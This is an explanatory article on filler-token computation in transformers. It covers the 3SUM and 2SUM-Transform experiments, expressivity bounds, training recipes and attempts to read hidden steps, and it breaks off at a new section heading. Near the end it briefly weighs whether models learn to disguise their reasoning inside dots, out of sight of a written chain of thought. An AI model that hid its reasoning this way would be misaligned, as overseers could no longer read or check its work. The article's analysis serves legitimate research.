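# How transformers learn to compute over filler tokens, and what supervision they need

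## What filler tokens are and how a transformer could compute over them

Filler tokens are tokens placed between a question and its answer that carry no information about the problem. They might be a row of dots, the numbers from 1 to 100, or a fixed list of words. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes and produces, usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model does as much arithmetic at a filler token as at any other token, and it can use the results when it produces the answer. *Catch Your Breath* (2025), a paper on models that pace their own output, lists memory, thinking, dummy, register and pause tokens as other terms for much the same thing.

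Suppose a model has to decide whether any two of the numbers 17, 58, 26 and 42 add up to 100. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) distinguishes three ways of answering. With a *chain of thought*, the model writes out its intermediate steps as tokens, here the sums of the six pairs (17 + 58 = 75, 17 + 26 = 43 and so on), then answers "yes" because 58 + 42 = 100. With *filler tokens*, six dots come between the question and the "yes". With an *immediate answer*, the "yes" directly follows the question. The *filler gain* is the accuracy with filler minus the accuracy with an immediate answer on the same problems, in percentage points. The dots are the same whatever the numbers are, so any gain has to come from what happens inside the model.

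### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, one of them is added to the text, and the model repeats the process on the longer text (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *Large Language Models explained briefly*). Its behavior depends entirely on its weights, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. A large model has billions of them. In training, the model is given a piece of text without its last token and predicts that token. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights to make the true token slightly more likely.

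A transformer passes text through a stack of layers to make a prediction. It first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates the vectors at all positions in parallel. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, according to Lee and Trott's *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at the others, and copies information from the positions that match. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. In models that generate text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

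*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each position the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so whatever an early layer stores there remains available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. The model makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer has added its result.

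### What happens at a dot

A transformer could use these parts to compute over dots. Suppose the input is the same four numbers, followed by six dots and the word "Answer". In the first layer, attention copies the values 17 and 58 into the residual stream at the first dot, and the feed-forward part adds them and stores 75. The same layer stores 17 + 26 = 43 at the second dot and 100 at the fifth. No sum depends on another, so all six are ready after one layer, though the text still shows only dots. In the second layer, attention at the word "Answer" finds the 100 stored at the fifth dot and copies the match into the residual stream, from which the model predicts "yes".

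All dots start from the same token vector and differ only in their position in the sequence. Transformers carry information about position alongside the tokens, and the weights have to map each dot's position to a computation. For example, the fifth dot might have to add the second and fourth numbers. Pfau and colleagues added extra positional information to their data to make this mapping easier to learn.

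A transformer can match pairs without dots, because attention already compares positions two at a time. It needs dots when a problem involves more comparisons than there are pairs. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that attention limits a transformer's parallel work to an amount that grows with the square of the sequence length. Dots raise this limit by lengthening the sequence. A hundred numbers form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples, and the gap widens as the list grows. Pfau and colleagues therefore built their main test, 3SUM, on triples.

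Filler tokens may also help because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a long question, only the last position can draw on the whole text, and each filler token after the question adds another position that can. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, suggest that this bottleneck accounts for some of the observed gains.

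### Width without depth

Dots add width (positions where the model can work in parallel) but not depth (the number of steps that can follow one another). Suppose ten numbered boxes each contain a slip naming another box, and the task is to start at box 3 and find the box reached after following five slips. Each lookup has to wait for the one before it. In a transformer, a result stored by one layer can be used at another position only in the next layer, so a model with L layers can perform at most L dependent steps before it must produce a token. Adding dots doesn't raise this limit, because every dot passes through the same L layers. The top layer's result at a dot doesn't reach the first layer at the next position, because the input there is just another dot.

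Writing out a step gets around the limit. If the model writes "box 7", the top layer's result becomes a token that enters the first layer at the next position, where L further layers can build on it. With T written tokens, the model can run through its layers T times in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the chain of thought as the only route in a transformer from later layers back to earlier ones.

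The limit applies to the shallowest method that solves a problem, which may not be the method a person would use. For example, following five slips need not take five layers. If each box has its own dot, one layer can store the box one slip ahead at each dot. The next layer can combine two of these entries to find the box two slips ahead, and the following layers can reach four and then eight slips ahead. A dot may need an entry that comes later in the row, which backward-only attention cannot reach. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that repeating the row once for every layer solves this problem. Filler can therefore help with some problems that look serial, if a parallel shortcut exists.

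For other problems, no such shortcut seems to fit into a fixed number of layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, to multiply sequences of permutations drawn from a set of sixty. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance. They also prove that a model whose chain of thought is replaced by filler cannot do better than the best fixed-depth computation, however it was trained. The theorem concerns growing inputs and does not rule out success on short ones. Models without a chain of thought did well up to a certain sequence length, which was greater for models with more layers.

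Longer inputs do add a little depth. Attention sums contributions from all earlier positions, and summing T numbers two at a time takes about log₂ T rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in elementary operations like these additions, and give an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on a text of T tokens. Making the text a thousand times longer raises this bound by about 200, which is negligible for most purposes.

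The architecture matters much more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) uses a similar count and finds that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open models in recent years. Depth would grow much faster in a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times, or in a model that feeds its hidden vectors back into the first layer without turning them into text. The argument that dots add no depth also holds for these designs, but "L layers" then refers to a larger depth. Outsiders do not always know which design a commercial model uses.

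### The formal counterpart

Complexity theory describes width and depth in terms of circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size in the input length n, with gates that can test whether enough of their inputs are on. Transformers that answer immediately stay within TC⁰, and Pfau and colleagues note that this remains true with polynomially many dots, since the circuit gets larger but no deeper. Dots may still allow a transformer to solve more problems inside the class, most naturally those with deeply nested quantifiers, such as "there exist i, j and k such that the i-th, j-th and k-th numbers sum to zero". If a statement has m variables, nᵐ dots are enough to give every possible assignment its own position, and the model can check all of them in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal used this idea to prove that fixed-depth transformers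 with polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Svete and colleagues showed that such results hold for different types of attention and vector sizes, but depend on numerical precision and depth. It is less clear whether transformers need the dots to solve all these problems. London and Kanade proved that dots strictly increase what transformers can solve when they compute with a constant number of bits. Whether this is also true when precision grows with the logarithm of the input length is unknown, and answering that would require progress on old problems about TC⁰.

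### From what weights can do to what training finds

These results concern *expressivity*, which is whether some setting of the weights solves a task, rather than *learnability*, which is whether training finds such a setting. Pfau and colleagues mention a heuristic estimate that a transformer with 10 million weights could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 inputs without any dots. Their own model had 34 million weights and, without dots, was close to guessing at twelve inputs. They regard the estimate as unrealistically loose, but even so, a model's failure to learn a task does not by itself prove that no setting of its weights could solve it.

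London and Kanade ran into the same difficulty when they trained a two-layer transformer on parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When they trained it only on the final answer, the model never beat chance at any length, with or without dots. They then added a target at each dot: whether the string contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A model can compute each of these directly from the input. The model with dots then learned the task, while the model without dots fell to chance by a length of 100 bits. Part of this difference may come from the hints, because the model without dots could not compute the same counts at its earlier positions and was given the running parity instead.

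Computing over dots would be hard to learn from ordinary text prediction. In a chain of thought, every step is a token to predict, so if the model gets 17 + 58 wrong, training corrects it at that position. This training signal on every intermediate step is called *dense supervision*. At a dot, the correct next token is usually another dot, which the model can predict perfectly whether or not its residual stream holds the correct sum, 75. The only training signal for what the dots should compute comes from the error on the final answer, which does not indicate which dot should have stored what.

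Small transformers trained from scratch learned to use dots on 3SUM only when their training data also contained suitable written steps. Large language models tested in 2023 gained almost nothing from filler, but many of those tested in 2025 and 2026 gain measurably, although nobody deliberately trained them to use it. Weights that can compute over filler can exist long before any model learns them, so the question is what training must supply for a model to learn them.

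## The test problems and the calculation the dots must carry out

To test whether training can teach a transformer to use dots, Pfau and colleagues built two problems that a small model cannot answer immediately but that split into many independent parts. *3SUM* contains more combinations than attention can compare directly. *2SUM-Transform* encodes the input and gives the key only at the end of the question.

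### 3SUM

The input in 3SUM is a list of tuples, each made of a few digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero. Addition works column by column and modulo 10, which means that only the last digit of each column's sum counts and nothing carries over. For example, 75 + 22 = 97, but 05 + 75 = 70, because 5 + 5 = 10 leaves a 0 in the second column. If the list is x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and each tuple has d digits, the answer is "True" when three different positions i, j and k satisfy

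xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ ≡ (0, 0, …, 0) (mod 10)

and "False" otherwise. The same three tuples have to give zero in all d columns. The main experiments used three digits and lists of 6 to 14 tuples, but two digits are enough to show how the problem works.

If the digits are purely random, three given tuples of three digits sum to zero with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A list of 12 tuples then contains a match only about one time in five, and a model could score about 80% by always answering "False". In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) trained a model of the same design on lists of seven tuples and avoided this imbalance by making "True" the correct answer for half of the lists. The data-generating program also alters tuples in some lists, which breaks existing matches or creates new ones.

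### Why one pass is thought to be too little

A list of n tuples contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Twelve tuples form 66 pairs and 220 triples, and fourteen form 91 pairs and 364 triples. Attention compares positions only two at a time, so Pfau and colleagues argue, heuristically and without a proof, that a transformer cannot solve 3SUM on long lists in one pass.

The idea comes from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023), which compares two related tasks. In Match2, the model marks every number in a list that sums to zero, modulo some M, with another number in the list. In Match3, it marks every number that belongs to a triple summing to zero modulo M, whereas 3SUM asks only whether the list contains such a triple. A single attention unit can solve Match2 for lists of any length, but a single layer can solve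 Match3 on long lists only if its size grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. Size here means the number of attention units times the dimension of their vectors times the bits per number.

In their proof, two people each hold half of the list. An attention unit outputs a weighted average over all positions, so each person can condense their half into a few numbers and send them to the other. If a small layer solved Match3, the two could find the answer by exchanging short messages. But some Match3 lists encode a problem known to need long messages, which is deciding whether two people's sets share any element.

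A proof in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) illustrates the difficulty by fixing the first number at 1. The output at the first position then depends on whether two of the other numbers sum to −1. Attention at the first position can only compare that position with each of the others, not the others with one another.

Both proofs concern a single layer and long lists, but the model that Pfau and colleagues trained has four layers and had trouble at twelve tuples. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that more layers do not help unless the model also grows with the list, and they support this with an informal argument about how few inputs each position can gather information on. They also assume that the feed-forward part can compute any function of the vector at its position. Under that assumption, twelve tuples would not be a problem, because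 their 36 digits fit into one vector of 384 numbers, the size in Pfau and colleagues' model, and the feed-forward part could check all 220 triples there. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect trouble as lists grow, but it does not predict the length at which a small trained model fails.

### Pair sums in place of triples

The way around the difficulty is to compute the sum of every pair first. A triple then consists of one pair sum and one further tuple, and attention can compare those two directly. Pfau and colleagues use the list A05 B75 C22 D13 as an example, in which the letters label the tuples. It has six pairs:

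| Pair | Sum | Third tuple needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 70 | 30 | no |
| A + C | 27 | 83 | no |
| A + D | 18 | 92 | no |
| B + C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B + D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C + D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

The tuple needed brings each column's sum to 0 modulo 10. C + D gives 35, and adding B gives 3 + 7 = 10 in the first column and 5 + 5 = 10 in the second, so the answer is "True". The last three rows give the same triple because it can be found from any of its three pairs.

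A transformer can carry out this calculation over dots in three layers:

1. In the first layer, attention at each dot copies two tuples from the input, and the feed-forward part adds them. The dot for C and D now holds 35.
2. In the second layer, attention at each dot compares the stored sum with all the input tuples. At the dot for C and D it finds B, and the model stores the fact that there is a match.
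3. In the third layer, attention at the answer position checks all the dots. If any of them holds a match, the model predicts "True".

The second step can work in the same way as Sanford and colleagues' solution to Match2. Their construction treats each digit as an angle, here one tenth of a full turn per unit. The attention score between a stored sum s and a tuple x is the cosine of the combined angle, added over the columns:

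score(s, x) = cos(2π(s₁ + x₁)/10) + … + cos(2π(s_d + x_d)/10)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the column sums to 0 modulo 10. For the stored sum 35, tuple B scores 2, the maximum for two columns. A scores 0.69 because only its second column matches, D scores −0.50 and C scores −1.31. Multiplying all scores by a large constant makes attention concentrate on B. To handle sums without a match, the construction includes a blank token that scores the same as a perfect match and therefore receives nearly all the attention when no tuple matches.

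The model also has to avoid counting a tuple twice. If a list contained 22 and 66, their sum would be 88, and adding 22 again would give zero. But that would use the same 22 twice, and the rules require three different positions. The second layer must therefore account for which tuples went into each sum as well as the sum itself.

Fourteen tuples give 91 pair sums, and comparing each sum with all 14 tuples takes 1,274 comparisons, more than enough to cover the 364 triples. Merrill and Sabharwal's general construction gives every assignment of the variables its own position, so it would use 14³ = 2,744 dots for i, j and k. The pair method needs far fewer dots because attention handles the third variable.

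An experiment with a different kind of network also suggests that a separate place for each pair helps. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compares three designs on a version of Match3 with a single yes-or-no answer. One uses standard attention, another uses attention that relates three positions at once, and the third keeps a vector for every pair of inputs and combines these vectors in threes. Standard attention lagged behind the other two as data and depth increased. In networks with few layers, the design with pair vectors did best, even with equal computing budgets.

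A four-layer transformer has room for the three steps, but a trained model may not follow them. Bharadwaj looked for traces of the calculation with the "logit lens", which converts the vectors inside a model into token predictions layer by layer. In the first two layers, the top predictions were mostly numbers from the input and from intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear among the top predictions in the third layer and dominated in the fourth, often with a number in second place. This order would fit a model that calculates first and then prepares its output. But it is weak evidence for the pair method, because lists of seven may be short enough to solve without dots, and the written steps in Bharadwaj's training data tested whole triples instead of summing pairs.

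### Written steps that can run in parallel

Pfau and colleagues turned the pair method into a *parallelizable chain of thought*, in which the model can compute each written step from the input alone. For the list above, the steps after the colon are "AB 70 AC 27 AD 18 BC 97 BD 88 CD B", followed by "ANS True". Each pair is followed by its sum, and the pairs always appear in the same order. If a third tuple brings the sum to zero, its letter replaces the pair's sum, so "CD" is followed by "B" instead of 35. By this rule, "BC" should be followed by "D" and "BD" by "C", but the printed example makes the replacement only for the last pair.

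None of these steps needs the result of an earlier one. The model could write 97 for B and C without having worked out A and B. The fourth pair is B and C in every list of four tuples, whatever the digits are, so each position has a fixed task. A model that has learned to produce these steps has therefore learned a calculation that it could also carry out over a row of dots. In the filler version of the data, dots replace the written steps and the rest stays the same.

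### Written steps that wait for earlier results

People usually reason by trying something, looking at the result and deciding what to do next, rather than working through every combination in a fixed order. Pfau and colleagues imitate this with an *instance-adaptive chain of thought*, whose steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It goes through triples rather than pairs and tests each triple one column at a time. A later column matters only if every earlier column sums to zero.

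Their example is the list A15 B75 C22 D13, which differs from the earlier list in one digit. The first columns of its four triples give:

- A, B, C: 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, which leaves 0
- A, B, D: 1 + 7 + 1 = 9
- A, C, D: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4
- B, C, D: 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, which leaves 0

Only the triples A, B, C and B, C, D pass, so only they appear in the text. The first entry is "A B C 15 75 22 2". It lists the triple's letters and values, then the sum of the second column modulo 10. Here the sum is 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which gives 2 rather than 0, so the triple fails on the second column. The next entry, "B C D 75 22 13 0", ends in 0 because 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, so the answer is "True".

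The sum of the second column must come after the sum of the first, and the place of each entry in the text depends on which earlier triples passed. If A is 05 instead of 15, the first column of A, B, C sums to 9 and that triple drops out. The entry for B, C, D then moves to the front, so the seventh item after the colon becomes the result for B, C, D instead of the result for A, B, C. No fixed assignment of calculations to positions can reproduce this text, so a model cannot replace each written item with a dot and do the same calculation there.

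The dependence comes from the method rather than from 3SUM itself, since both kinds of written steps solve the problem. A model trained on the second kind could still use dots if it discovered the pair method or another parallel method by itself. Pfau and colleagues included the second kind because a language model that learns from ordinary text would mostly see reasoning like it.

The two kinds also differ in length. The pair method lists every pair, so its length grows with the square of the number of tuples. The instance-adaptive steps list only the triples that pass the first column. With random digits, about one in ten pass, or roughly 36 of the 364 triples in a list of fourteen tuples. In the worst case, all of them pass and the length grows with the cube of the number of tuples. Pfau and colleagues removed the longest 5% of sequences from the training data to save computing power.

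### What the researchers simplified

Several choices made 3SUM easier to learn or reduced the compute it required. The model receives each tuple as one vector of zeros and ones rather than as text. The ones mark the value of each digit and the tuple's position in the list. With three digits and fourteen tuples, the vector has about 10 × 3 + 14 = 44 entries, and a learned layer converts it into the 384 numbers of the residual stream. Each tuple therefore takes up a single position, and the model doesn't have to assemble it from separate digits. Pfau and colleagues estimate that with one token per digit, they would have needed lists √(2d) times as long, where d is the number of digits, to get the same gap between filler and immediate answers. For three digits, that factor is about 2.4. The longer lists would have multiplied the compute by two to four.

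The position markers in the input and the letters in the written steps help the model match each dot's place in the row to a pair. In a list of fourteen, the first 13 pairs contain A, the next 12 start with B, and so on. Constructions that give each dot a task this way involve remainders of position numbers, and Pfau and colleagues say it is unclear whether a transformer's usual position information lets it compute these in general. The letters show the model during training which tuples each written step combines.

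They also shortened the written steps by dropping one character at random from each group of two. The steps for A05 B75 C22 D13 might then read "A 7 C 2 D 1 B 9 D 8 C B", where "A 7" is what remains of "AB 70". The model cannot predict which character will be kept, so its best prediction gives the two candidates equal probability, which requires computing both. The shortcut therefore saves time, but the model must still calculate the full sum. It also explains the number of dots. With two characters per pair, the steps for fourteen tuples take 182 tokens, and the filler sequences for the same number of tuples contain 184 dots, about twice as many as the pair method needs.

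### 2SUM-Transform

The second problem, 2SUM-Transform, asks how many pairs in a list sum to zero. A standard transformer can count such pairs in one pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the input by shifting each digit by its own amount, again modulo 10. They drew ten sets of shifts at random in advance, numbered P₀ to P₉. Each example uses one set, and that set's number comes at the end of the question.

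Suppose the true list is 17, 93, 46, 64, which contains two pairs that sum to zero, 17 + 93 and 46 + 64. If the set P₅ shifts the four tuples by 19, 11, 74 and 20, the model receives 26, 04, 10, 84, followed by P₅. In this disguised list, neither of the true pairs sums to zero, but 26 and 84 do, although their true values, 17 and 64, do not. Comparing the disguised tuples directly would therefore give the wrong count.

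Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so nothing the model computes at 26 can depend on the key. If the model answers immediately, it has to recover all the tuples and count the pairs in the little space between the key and the answer. It could compute a result for every possible key at the input positions and pick the right one at the end, but this would take ten times as many comparisons. People put language models in a similar position when they paste in a long document and ask their question below it.

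The filler in this problem is the disguised input, repeated after the key with a dot after each tuple, as in 26 . 04 . 10 . 84. Because this copy comes after the key, attention can fetch the key in one layer, and the feed-forward part of that layer can undo the shift, which turns 26 back into 17 and 04 into 93. In the next layer, attention at 93 can find 17 among the earlier tuples, and attention at 64 can find 46. The answer position then only needs to count the matches. In the chain-of-thought version, the true tuples replace the dots, as in 26 17 04 93. Both versions grow linearly with the length of the list, whereas in 3SUM they grow with its square.

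Repeated input is a less strict kind of filler than a row of dots. It carries information about the problem, though only information the model has already received, and it puts each tuple at the position where the model needs it. In 3SUM, by contrast, the model has to learn which tuples to fetch for each of many identical dots. Success on 2SUM-Transform therefore shows that a model can use extra positions after the question, but only 3SUM tests whether it can also learn to divide the work among identical tokens.

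## Training that works: dots mixed with written steps that can run in parallel

Pfau and colleagues got a small transformer to solve 3SUM over dots by training it on a mix of sequences. Half contained a parallelizable chain of thought, with its pair sums in a fixed order, and the other half had dots instead of the chain of thought. On lists of twelve tuples, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots, while a model of the same size that answered immediately reached 66%.

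### The recipe

The model is a scaled-down version of Llama, a family of open language models from Meta. It has 34 million weights, four layers, residual-stream vectors of 384 numbers, and six attention heads, which work in parallel. Pfau and colleagues started from random weights, without pretraining on text. They trained the model on 10 million problems for five epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on 2,000 others. They trained it to predict every token after the list, which included the written steps in one half of the data, the dots in the other half, and the final "True" or "False" in both.

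The immediate-answer model trained for 25 epochs, using only problems with no tokens between the question and the answer. Counting repeats, it trained on 250 million such examples, while the mixed model trained on 25 million sequences with dots. But a twelve-tuple problem takes up more than 150 tokens with dots and only about 14 without, so the immediate-answer model had no advantage in compute. Even with five times the epochs, it processed only about half as many tokens as the mixed model.

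The two models also trained with different settings. The baseline's training was unstable with the original settings, so Pfau and colleagues raised its weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, from 0.01 to 0.1. They also halved the limit on the size of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights. They did not tune the mixed model's settings. The changes make training steadier, but strong weight decay may also keep a model from finding solutions that need large weights, such as attention that picks out a single matching tuple. This effect would have to be large to explain the 34-point gap, but a search over several settings would have shown how much of the gap depends on them.

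### Longer lists and wider tuples

With six tuples of three digits, the model learned 3SUM both with and without dots. The gap between the two conditions then grew as the list got longer, up to twelve tuples. Pfau and colleagues argue from this that the model without dots failed because the longer problems required more computation than it could do in one pass. If the data format had been the cause, the model would have struggled with short lists too. They add that 25 epochs were probably too few for the model without dots at eight tuples, so the gap measured at that length may be too large.

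Pfau and colleagues call the baseline's score of 66% at twelve tuples near random, but they do not give the share of "True" lists in the data. With purely random digits, a model could score about 80% by always answering "False", so the labels must have been more even than that. If two thirds of the lists had the same answer, a model could score 66% by always giving that answer, whereas with an even split the score would mean that the model had learned something. The result at fourteen tuples points toward guessing, because the baseline scored higher there, about 71%, although the problem is harder. Better calculation would not explain that rise, but a shift in the share of labels would.

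Even when a baseline does no better than chance, one pass may still be enough to solve the problem. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of small trained models. The models failed on parity, as several of the theories predict, but they could not even fit their training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that training got stuck, which is a different cause from the one the theories give. Training could also have got stuck on 3SUM at twelve tuples. Longer lists make the problem harder to learn as well as harder to express, so a gap that grows with length fits both explanations.

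Pfau and colleagues also made the problem harder without lengthening the list, by giving each tuple more digits. They wanted to know whether a model with many more layers, which can do more in one pass, would need an impractical number of dots to benefit. The number of dots depends only on the number of tuples, so an eight-tuple problem has as many dots with six-digit tuples as with three-digit ones, but the model has more columns to add at each dot. With eight tuples, dots helped once the tuples had six digits. With ten tuples, three digits were enough. Dots can therefore help on short inputs if each item is complex enough. Pfau and colleagues infer that adding integers will be too simple to reveal a benefit in large models, and suggest that natural-language tasks may be complex enough.

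The size of the gap at eight tuples is hard to interpret because the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the baseline. In one passage, the baseline trains on a mixture of written steps and immediate answers and is tested without any intermediate tokens, so the gap measures the value of having dots. In another, it trains on a mixture of dots and instance-adaptive steps and is tested with dots. Both models would then have dots, and the gap would measure the effect of training on different kinds of written steps. The caption for the ten-tuple results mentions instance-adaptive steps and immediate answers, which fits the first description, so the researchers may have used that baseline at eight tuples too.

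They chose a mixed baseline because it did better than one trained only on immediate answers, which makes the comparison stricter, and they also show some of the weaker results. The mixed baseline's better performance means that written steps in the training data can improve a model's immediate answers, at least on short lists. The baseline in the length experiment was trained without written steps, so the 34-point difference includes any effect of the extra supervision as well as the effect of the dots.

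### 2SUM-Transform

On 2SUM-Transform, where the model counts matching pairs in a list whose key comes last, the best runs gave these results:

| What comes before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 95.1% |
| Filler (the input repeated, with dots) | 93.6% |
| Nothing | 78.7% |
| Always guessing the commonest count | 63% |

Written steps score 16.4 points higher than the immediate answer (95.1 against 78.7), and filler scores 14.9 points higher (93.6). Filler thus recovers about 91% of the benefit of written steps, which Pfau and colleagues round to 90%. The remaining gap of 1.5 points may be noise. The first two rows come from one model and separate parts of the test data. If each part held about 1,000 problems, chance alone would produce a difference of around one point.

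The immediate-answer model reached 75% within the first epoch and then hardly improved. Pfau and colleagues conclude that it learned little beyond the statistics of the labels. But it learned more than which count is most common, since always giving that count would score 63%.

Each figure in the table is the highest from five runs with different random starting weights, because results varied considerably between runs. Reporting the best run is appropriate for a claim about expressivity, since one success proves that suitable weights exist. But it does not show how reliably training finds them, and the paper gives neither an average nor the number of successful runs. The 91% also depends on the best runs of both the mixed model and the baseline, so it could change if the runs were repeated.

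For 3SUM, Pfau and colleagues report the best epoch of each run. This slightly favors the baseline, because they chose its best epoch from 25 and the mixed model's from five.

### How the written steps could teach the dots

A sequence of dots doesn't specify what the model should calculate at each dot. But the same weights process both halves of the training data, and the written steps in one half occupy the same positions as the dots in the other. This may be how training on the written steps teaches the model what to calculate at the dots.

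In the list A05 B75 C22 D13, the fourth pair is B and C. In a sequence with written steps, the model has to predict the pair's sum, 97, or one digit of it. If it gets the sum wrong, training adjusts the weights that fetched the two tuples and added them. In a sequence of dots, the model applies the same weights at the same position. If those weights use position to find B and C, they will fetch the same tuples at a dot, and the sum will be in the residual stream even though the model isn't trained to predict it there.

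Randomly shortening the written steps may have encouraged the model to use position to determine which tuples to add. When "BC 97" becomes "B 9", the remaining "B" could stand for A and B, B and C, or B and D, so the letter alone does not identify the tuples.

The model would then have less to learn from the dot sequences. It has to learn to print a dot where it would otherwise print a sum, and to compare with the third tuple early enough for the answer position to read the result from the hidden vectors. The error on the final answer might be enough to train this, even if it is too weak to train the whole calculation from the start.

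Pfau and colleagues did not test this account directly, but one of their controls on 2SUM-Transform supports it. A model trained on a mixture of written steps and immediate answers did worse at immediate answers than a model trained on those alone. The written steps provided the same supervision as in the successful recipe, but the immediate-answer sequences had no extra positions where the model could reuse what it had learned.

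Training on written steps without dots in the mix does not seem to be enough either to teach a model to calculate without writing. When He and colleagues erased their small transformers' written steps, accuracy fell to chance even on the least serial kinds of multiplication they tried.

Later methods match blank positions to written steps by design. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) places a fixed number of blocks of blank tokens between question and answer, each meant to represent one written step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead replaces written steps with padding in stages, so the model gradually has to rely on its hidden vectors.

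### Are the dots really used?

A model that answers correctly after 184 dots might still do all its computation at the answer position. To rule this out, Pfau and colleagues froze all the weights of a model trained on lists of fourteen tuples, except those of the last attention layer. They then retrained that layer to give the answer from fewer dots, and repeated this with different numbers of dots.

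The retraining is necessary because the original model has seen only full rows, so removing dots without retraining might have lowered accuracy just because the input looked unfamiliar. The earlier layers are frozen, so the new last layer has to work mostly with what they have already stored. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, about 110, so the dots hold information that helps the model answer.

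A retrained layer can also learn to do calculations itself, and longer rows of dots might help it do so. Pfau and colleagues tested this on an easier problem, using lists of ten one-digit numbers, which another model had solved perfectly by answering immediately. They took a model trained with dots on this problem and retrained its last layer in the same way. It reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried, so retraining does not by itself make a model depend on dots. This control is limited because the problem is so easy that the retrained layer has nothing to gain from calculating over more positions. A stricter control would use the same hard lists and freeze the early layers of a model that had never learned to use dots.

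Pfau and colleagues explain the 60% by noting that the row has about twice as many dots as there are pairs, so an efficient method should need only half the dots. This does not quite fit the idea that each dot copies the work of the written step in its place. The written steps use two tokens per pair and spread the 91 pairs over the whole row, so the first 110 tokens cover only the 55 pairs that start with one of the first five tuples. With only those tokens, the model would miss any match among the other nine tuples, which form 84 of the 364 triples, or 23%.

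Suppose three lists in ten are "True", usually with one match. A model that followed the written order exactly and used only the first 110 dots would then misclassify about 7% of all lists, putting its accuracy near 93% rather than 98%. The retrained layer may have made up the difference by checking some triples itself. Otherwise, the model must have packed its sums into fewer dots or arranged them in another order. The written steps may well have determined which sums the model learned to calculate, but not where it stores each one.

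### Recovering the hidden steps

Bharadwaj tried to read the calculation from a model trained on equal parts written steps and dots. Using the logit lens, Bharadwaj had found that the last layer often ranked a number second, just below the dot. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) later applied the logit lens to the filler positions of large pretrained models.

Bharadwaj then changed the program that generates text so that whenever a dot ranked first, it added the highest-ranked token that was not a dot and let the model continue from there. In an earlier post on the same experiment, Bharadwaj reported that the final answers always matched those from ordinary rows of dots. Replacing the dots with random tokens gave much lower agreement.

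This seems to reveal the hidden calculation, and it fits the account in which the model carries out its learned steps and only overwrites them with dots at the end. But the agreement concerns only the final "True" or "False", and Bharadwaj does not report how many of the recovered steps were correct. The procedure also changes what the model is doing. Half of its training sequences contained written steps, so once a number appears in the text, the model may carry on as it would in a chain of thought. The recovered steps would then show that the model can still write out the calculation, not that it performs the calculation when it sees only dots. A cleaner test would leave the dots in place and compare the second-ranked token at each dot with the correct sum.

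It is also unclear which steps the model had learned. The paper describes instance-adaptive steps for lists of seven tuples, and a model should not be able to compute such steps in parallel at the dots. But many of the decoded sequences in the paper alternate between a position label and a single digit, with labels that run from 0 to 9 in mostly rising order, as shortened pair sums for ten tuples would. Training on pair sums would be consistent with Pfau and colleagues' recipe. If the model instead trained on instance-adaptive steps, the recovered text cannot be a record of work that it did in parallel at the dots.

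A reader who commented on Bharadwaj's post found the result unsurprising because each dot replaces exactly one written token, so the model has no reason to change its calculation and only needs to swap the output in the last layers. The reader proposed harder versions, such as one dot for every two written tokens or random filler instead of a constant dot, to test whether a model can reorganize its work when the positions no longer line up. This objection weakens the case that the experiment shows models learning to disguise their reasoning. The reader's explanation of why the mixed recipe works is much the same as the one based on shared weights.

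A researcher may be able to read a number from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it to produce its answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) runs causal tests to check whether small transformers that convert numbers to other bases use candidate intermediate values. A causal test for 3SUM would replace the sum stored at one dot with a sum that completes a triple. If the model uses that dot as the pair method requires, its answer should change from "False" to "True".

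## Training that fails: dots alone, and steps that depend on earlier steps

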